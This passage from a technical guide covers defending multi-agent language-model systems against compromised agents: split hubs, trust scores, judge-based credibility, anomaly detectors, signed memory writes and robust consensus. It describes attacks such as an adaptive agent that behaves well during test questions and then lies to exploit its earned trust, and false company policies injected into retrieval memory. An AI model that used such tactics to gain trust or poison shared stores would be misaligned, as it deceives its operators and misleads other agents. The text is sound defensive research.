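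*Improving the Robustness of the XRP Ledger Network via Edge Augmentation Strategies* (2026) examines a payment network in which each participant chooses a list of peers to trust. An attacker who disables the nodes that hold this network together can stop participants from agreeing on transactions. Adding about three links per node made the network substantially more robust, and some ways of adding them worked at least as well as an earlier method that rearranged the existing links. The study measured whether participants could still reach one another, so its evidence is about hubs that fail.

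Extra reading costs money and can distract agents. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, varied how many of the ten possible links among five agents were used. Accuracy stopped improving at six links and fell beyond seven, probably because the agents had too much to read.

### Splitting a hub

If one node still has too much influence, the designer can divide that influence among several hubs. Suppose three equal hubs replace the one in the star, each leaf gives all three equal weight, and each hub has an independent 10% chance of being compromised.

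| Compromised hubs | Leaf's settled belief | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 72.9% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 24.3% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.1% |

With three hubs instead of one, a leaf gets the answer wrong only when at least two are compromised, so the chance of misleading it falls from 10% to 2.8%. Its average belief stays at 0.82. Splitting the hub therefore helps when agents act on whichever answer they think more likely, but not if the designer cares only about average belief.

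The chance that at least one hub is compromised also rises, from 10% to 27%. This added risk outweighs the benefit if one hub can do harm alone, for example by approving a payment or leaking a password. Such powers should require agreement between hubs.

Three hubs are no safer than one if they always fail together. The chance of misleading the leaves is then 10% again, and if half of each hub's failures are shared, it is about 5.8%. Three copies of one model with the same instructions may well make the same mistakes, and three documents copied from one original will contain its errors. A tester can check for shared failures by giving the hubs the same difficult questions and counting how often two or more are wrong together.

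Three hubs cost about three times as much to run as one, and they will sometimes disagree. If another agent settles these disagreements, that agent becomes the new hub. A short program that counts votes is also a hub, but a person can check all of its code.

### Making readers more resistant

Abedini and colleagues suggest several ways to make agents harder to persuade, including stricter standing instructions, checks against verified databases, and telling agents to examine a claim before accepting it. In their experiments, instructions that made the honest agents more persuasive helped most consistently. In the averaging model, persuasive honest agents take attention away from the attacker, so such instructions shouldn't help leaves that read only a compromised hub. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model tested, stayed highly vulnerable regardless of its instructions.

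Resistance can slow agreement or prevent it. An agent that keeps 90% of its weight on its current opinion, but has no attachment to its prior, moves only 65% of the way to a fixed hub's opinion in ten rounds. The delay helps only if someone finds the hub's error in time.

Workers who stay attached to their priors never fully converge. If two workers with priors of 0.9 and 0.3 read the same sound hub, they settle at 0.96 and 0.72 when their susceptibility is 0.6. When it is 0.2, they settle at 0.92 and 0.44, so the second worker never accepts the right answer.

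Lower susceptibility also weakens a sound hub, so selective resistance is best. An agent that checks claims against evidence may resist false ones more than true ones, while an agent told to distrust everyone resists both.

### Adjusting trust by track record

Trust scores are one way to make resistance selective. In the defence that Abedini and colleagues tested, the system's owner grades each agent on questions with known answers and attaches a trust score to its messages. The other agents are told to follow the most trusted sources instead of the simple majority.

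The experiments tested three ways of setting each agent's trust score. In the warm-up version, agents first answer ten test questions, and each agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. The version with random updates starts every agent at 0.5 and adjusts the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. The combined version uses both the warm-up and the random updates.

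An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly, then starts lying. The table gives the share of honest agents' answers that went from right to wrong, averaged over the attacker's three positions and both question sets.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up | Random updates | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
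| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

Against an ordinary attacker, the warm-up version cut the average success rate by about two thirds. It worked even when the attacker was at the hub, where the averaging model predicts that attention weights make no difference. With GPT-5 mini, the success rate averaged 0.02 over three positions, so the hub attacker can't have succeeded much more than 6% of the time. A leaf that can read only the hub apparently relies on its own view when the hub has a low score.

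Against an adaptive attacker, fixed scores were far worse than no defence, because the agents had instructions to follow a lying agent with an excellent record. The combined version undid most of this damage, but its average of 0.22 only matched the average with no defence. It improved results for Ministral and Qwen3 and worsened them for the other three models. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, since a real attacker may not know which questions are tests. Even so, designers should never freeze trust scores after a test that agents can recognise.

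The owner must know the answers to about 20 of every 100 real questions, which is a serious drawback. A ten-question test is also imprecise. An agent that is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of scoring 6 or lower, which would cut its trust from 0.64 to 0.36 or less. The scheme grades only the answer each agent gives before the discussion, so the owner should also check what agents argue for later. An attacker who cares about only one kind of decision may never fail a test on other subjects.

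Whoever holds the answer key and sets the scores can decide whom everyone believes, and so becomes a hub that needs protection.

### Scores from a judge

Credibility scoring, the method that Ebrahimi and colleagues propose, replaces the answer key with a judge, usually another language model. Each agent starts with a score such as 0.5. After every question, the judge rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The update is

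new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × rating)

With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent's score drops from 0.50 to 0.47 if its contribution to a completely wrong answer was 0.6. A coordinator then gives more weight to agents with higher scores.

Most tests used five agents, three of them adversarial. On school mathematics problems, the scores raised accuracy from 23% to 43% for Llama 3.2 agents linked in a chain, and from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5 agents linked at random. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy with the scores stayed around 31% whether there were one or four adversaries, while a coordinator without them never exceeded 24%.

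Simple majority voting did better than credibility scoring on the mathematics problems, even when most of the agents were dishonest. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, so these adversaries were not fully stubborn. A determined attacker would probably do more harm.

The method also depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a much smaller model cut Qwen2.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 54%. On programming tasks, GPT-4o mini graded too poorly, and after discussion the scored team did no better than a single agent. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to grade such work might be better used to do it. Judges have improved a great deal since these tests, but they must now recognise the mistakes of agents that have also improved.

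### Detecting agents that stand out

A detector can work without answers or judges by looking for agents whose messages differ from everyone else's. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each message into an embedding and combines it with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole group. It trains the detector only on normal runs, randomly distorting some embeddings in place of real attacks. The detector then ranks agents by how much they differ from the others, and the software cuts the links of the highest-ranked agents.

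In star networks whose compromised agents had received malicious instructions, BlindGuard cut attack success on CommonsenseQA after three rounds from 50% to 22%. A rival detector trained on labelled attacks cut it to 19%, but that training helped less against a new kind of attack. When trained only on malicious instructions and tested on corrupted memories in a star, the rival rated a compromised agent as more suspicious than an honest one 64% of the time, compared with 76% for BlindGuard and 50% for guessing.

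These tests made detection easier by always compromising exactly three agents and having the detectors flag exactly three. A real operator doesn't know how many agents are compromised, and each false alarm removes an honest one. Differing from the other agents is also a poor sign that an agent is wrong. If a compromised hub has already converted its leaves, the one worker that still has the right answer may look the most suspicious. Miao and colleagues reduce this problem by running the detector after the first messages, before they spread further. Cutting off an orchestrator can also stop the whole system, so an alarm about a hub should bring in a replacement or a person.

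An owner with a reliable supply of checked answers should use them, because they test directly whether an agent is right. Without them, a detector is a reasonable way to choose which messages a person reviews first.

### Controlling and recording writes

Trust scores for agents do little about a bad document or memory entry, since any agent may retrieve it. The first protection is to limit write access. Most agents that consult a refund policy, for example, have no reason to edit it and can use a read-only copy. When agents do need to write to a store, the software should record each entry's author, time, and source. These records also make repair easier because they show which later conclusions depend on a bad entry.

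*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combines such records with a mathematical limit on what one bad entry can do. When an entry arrives by the approved route, a server uses a secret key to compute a signature from its text, session and time. The agent reads only entries with valid signatures. False company policies that an outsider put straight into the store misled the agent in 93% to 100% of 15 scenarios without this check, and in none with it. A filter that looked for suspicious wording still let through 87% to 100% of them.

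Sharma also proves that a fixed filter cannot guarantee safety against an attacker with unlimited attempts if it judges entries only by their content. The proof assumes that plausible text exists close to any query, a realistic assumption for ordinary business documents.

A signature doesn't help when a legitimate user supplies the false entry, so the system also retrieves 20 signed entries, draws five random samples of five, answers the question from each sample, and takes a majority vote. One bad entry among the 20 has a 25% chance of being in each sample. Even if it misleads the model every time it is present, the false answer wins only when the entry is in at least three of the five samples, which happens 10.4% of the time. In 450 trials, the agent gave the false answer 8.0% of the time.

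This limit weakens quickly as bad entries accumulate. It is 40% with two bad entries among 20 and 68% with three. Bringing it back to 10% would take 39 retrieved entries in the first case and 57 in the second. The guarantee therefore depends on something else keeping the number of bad entries small, such as a cap on how much each user can write or a check for near-duplicates. It also depends on the key staying secret and every write going through the signing server.

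In the vote, a judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label, even if that label is "malicious". An operator should block the answer in that case. With three labels, the malicious label can also tie for first place with only two votes, and the proof doesn't cover this case. When the attacker used reworded entries in a small store, the measured rates were slightly above the limit in all three tests (43.1% against 41.5% in one), though within sampling error.

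Each question takes ten model calls instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. If only one of 20 retrieved entries contains the right answer, most of the random samples will also miss it, so the method suits stores where several entries support each fact.

Sharma compared this with a simpler defence, in which the model answers once with memory and once without, and ignores memory if the answers differ. It let through only 3.8% of attacks, but offers no guarantee. It would presumably also reject correct memories of company rules that the model couldn't otherwise know, which defeats the purpose of having a memory.

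Strict controls also slow honest corrections. If correcting a policy takes three approvals and a week, the hub stays wrong for that week. A designer can allow anyone to suspend a document quickly while restricting who can rewrite it.

### Discarding extreme opinions

Another approach changes how agents combine what they read, so that a few dishonest sources can't shift their opinions far. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study a rule for agents whose opinions are numbers. The designer sets F, the number of dishonest agents to tolerate. Each agent discards up to F of the highest opinions above its own and up to F of the lowest below its own, then averages the rest with its own.

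Suppose an agent at 0.8 reads opinions of 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and F is 1. It discards 0 and 0.9, then averages the remaining opinions with its own and moves to 0.77. Averaging all of them would have brought it down to 0.64. If no honest agent reads more than F dishonest sources, the honest agents' opinions always stay within the range of their starting opinions.

Staying in that range doesn't guarantee agreement. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, eight agents form two groups of four. Each agent reads the other three members of its own group and two members of the other, and F is 2. If the groups start with different opinions, each agent discards both opinions from the other group, so no opinion ever changes, even though all the agents are honest.

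LeBlanc and colleagues prove a necessary and sufficient condition for agreement when up to F agents are dishonest and each tells all its readers the same thing. Any two separate groups must together contain at least F + 1 agents that each read at least F + 1 others outside their own group, unless every agent in one of the groups does so.

An orchestrator can tell different workers different things, so a stricter condition is needed. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) shows that, when each agent has up to F dishonest sources, it is sufficient that in every pair of groups, at least one contains an agent that reads 2F + 1 others outside its group. The survey describes this stronger condition as the tradeoff for a method that is practical to compute.

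This protection mostly requires more links. According to *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems*, a set of slides on this work, a network stays (r, s)-robust when a new agent joins if that agent reads at least r + s − 1 existing agents. To tolerate F dishonest agents under the condition of LeBlanc and colleagues, each new agent therefore needs 2F + 1 links, or three links for one dishonest agent.

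The rule fails badly in a star network with F = 1 because each leaf discards the hub's opinion whenever it differs from its own. The hub then has no influence on the leaves, whether it is sound or compromised. The rule also discards the opinion of a lone expert who is right when everyone else is wrong. It works better for combining several independent estimates of the same quantity, such as cost forecasts, than for a system that relies on a correct anchor.

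### Placing hardened nodes

A designer who wants to keep an anchor can instead harden a few positions to keep them reliable. For a software agent, hardening might mean fixed instructions, a fixed model version and no access to untrusted web pages. *Improving Network Connectivity and Robustness Using Trusted Nodes* (Abbas, Laszka and Koutsoukos, 2017) shows that hardening the right few nodes can do as much as adding many links. In one of the paper's examples, losing two nodes can split the network. After two well-chosen nodes are hardened, the network splits only if at least four of the others are lost.

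In the earlier network, one connecting agent joins two groups of five, so losing it splits the network. Hardening only the connector isn't enough, because losing its contact in either group still cuts off the rest of that group. If both contacts are hardened too, losing any number of the other eight agents can't separate those that remain, because each of the eight has a direct link to a hardened agent and the three hardened agents are linked in a chain.

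*Resilient consensus protocol in the presence of trusted nodes* shows that honest agents can reach agreement despite any number of attacks on the other nodes if the trusted nodes form a connected dominating set, meaning that they are connected to one another and every other node is adjacent to at least one of them. In a star network, the hub alone is enough. This supports concentrating protection on a hub, but only if the protection works, because the guarantee assumes that trusted nodes never fail.

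Finding the smallest set of nodes that gives a required level of robustness is NP-hard. Abbas and colleagues start with a connected dominating set and remove nodes one at a time as long as the network still meets the requirement. As with greedy placement, a designer with a small system can check every set.

Trusted nodes help only if others can use them. *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which players tried to agree while adversaries worked against them. Showing players that some participants were definitely honest had almost no effect on how often they agreed. The exception was games with five adversaries and messaging between players, where players agreed significantly more often with at least two known honest participants than with none. A hardened agent should therefore be able to explain its answer, and other agents need instructions on when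 to rely on it.

### An audit list

The thresholds below are starting points that a designer can adjust to the stakes. A pass also requires enough trials. If there are no failures in 60 independent attempts, we can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. With no failures in ten attempts, we can be that confident only that the rate is below about 26%.

| What to measure | What counts as a pass | When to repeat |
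|---|---|---|
| Sources in a sample of agents' contexts | Every item traces to a node on the map | After adding an agent, tool or store |
| Effect on final decisions of replacing one source with a wrong copy | No unprotected source changes more than 5% of decisions | After changing a model, prompt or document collection |
| Workers' accuracy without the hub, and the share of tasks for which the hub is wrong | The hub's share is below the break-even chance, with a margin for costly errors | Every quarter, and after any incident |
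| Questions on which two or more of the split hubs are wrong together | Few enough to keep the chance of a wrong majority below the designer's limit | After changing any hub's model, instructions or sources |
| Wrong reports that the orchestrator accepts, and correct ones it rejects | At most 5% of each, with obvious and subtle errors counted separately | After changing the orchestrator or its workers |
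| Success of a test attacker that behaves well until it has earned trust | Lower than with no trust scores | After changing the scoring or the test questions |
| Attempts to write to a test copy of each store without permission | All fail, and the log records each one | After changing permissions, keys or storage software |
| Documents that the retrieval count flags | Each has an owner, a known origin and a recent check of its content | After each large upload, and every month |
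| Time to find and remove a harmless false entry and everything derived from it | Shorter than the time assumed in the damage estimate | Every quarter |
| Loss of each unprotected node, and of likely combinations | The remaining agents can still reach a hardened node | After changing the links between agents |
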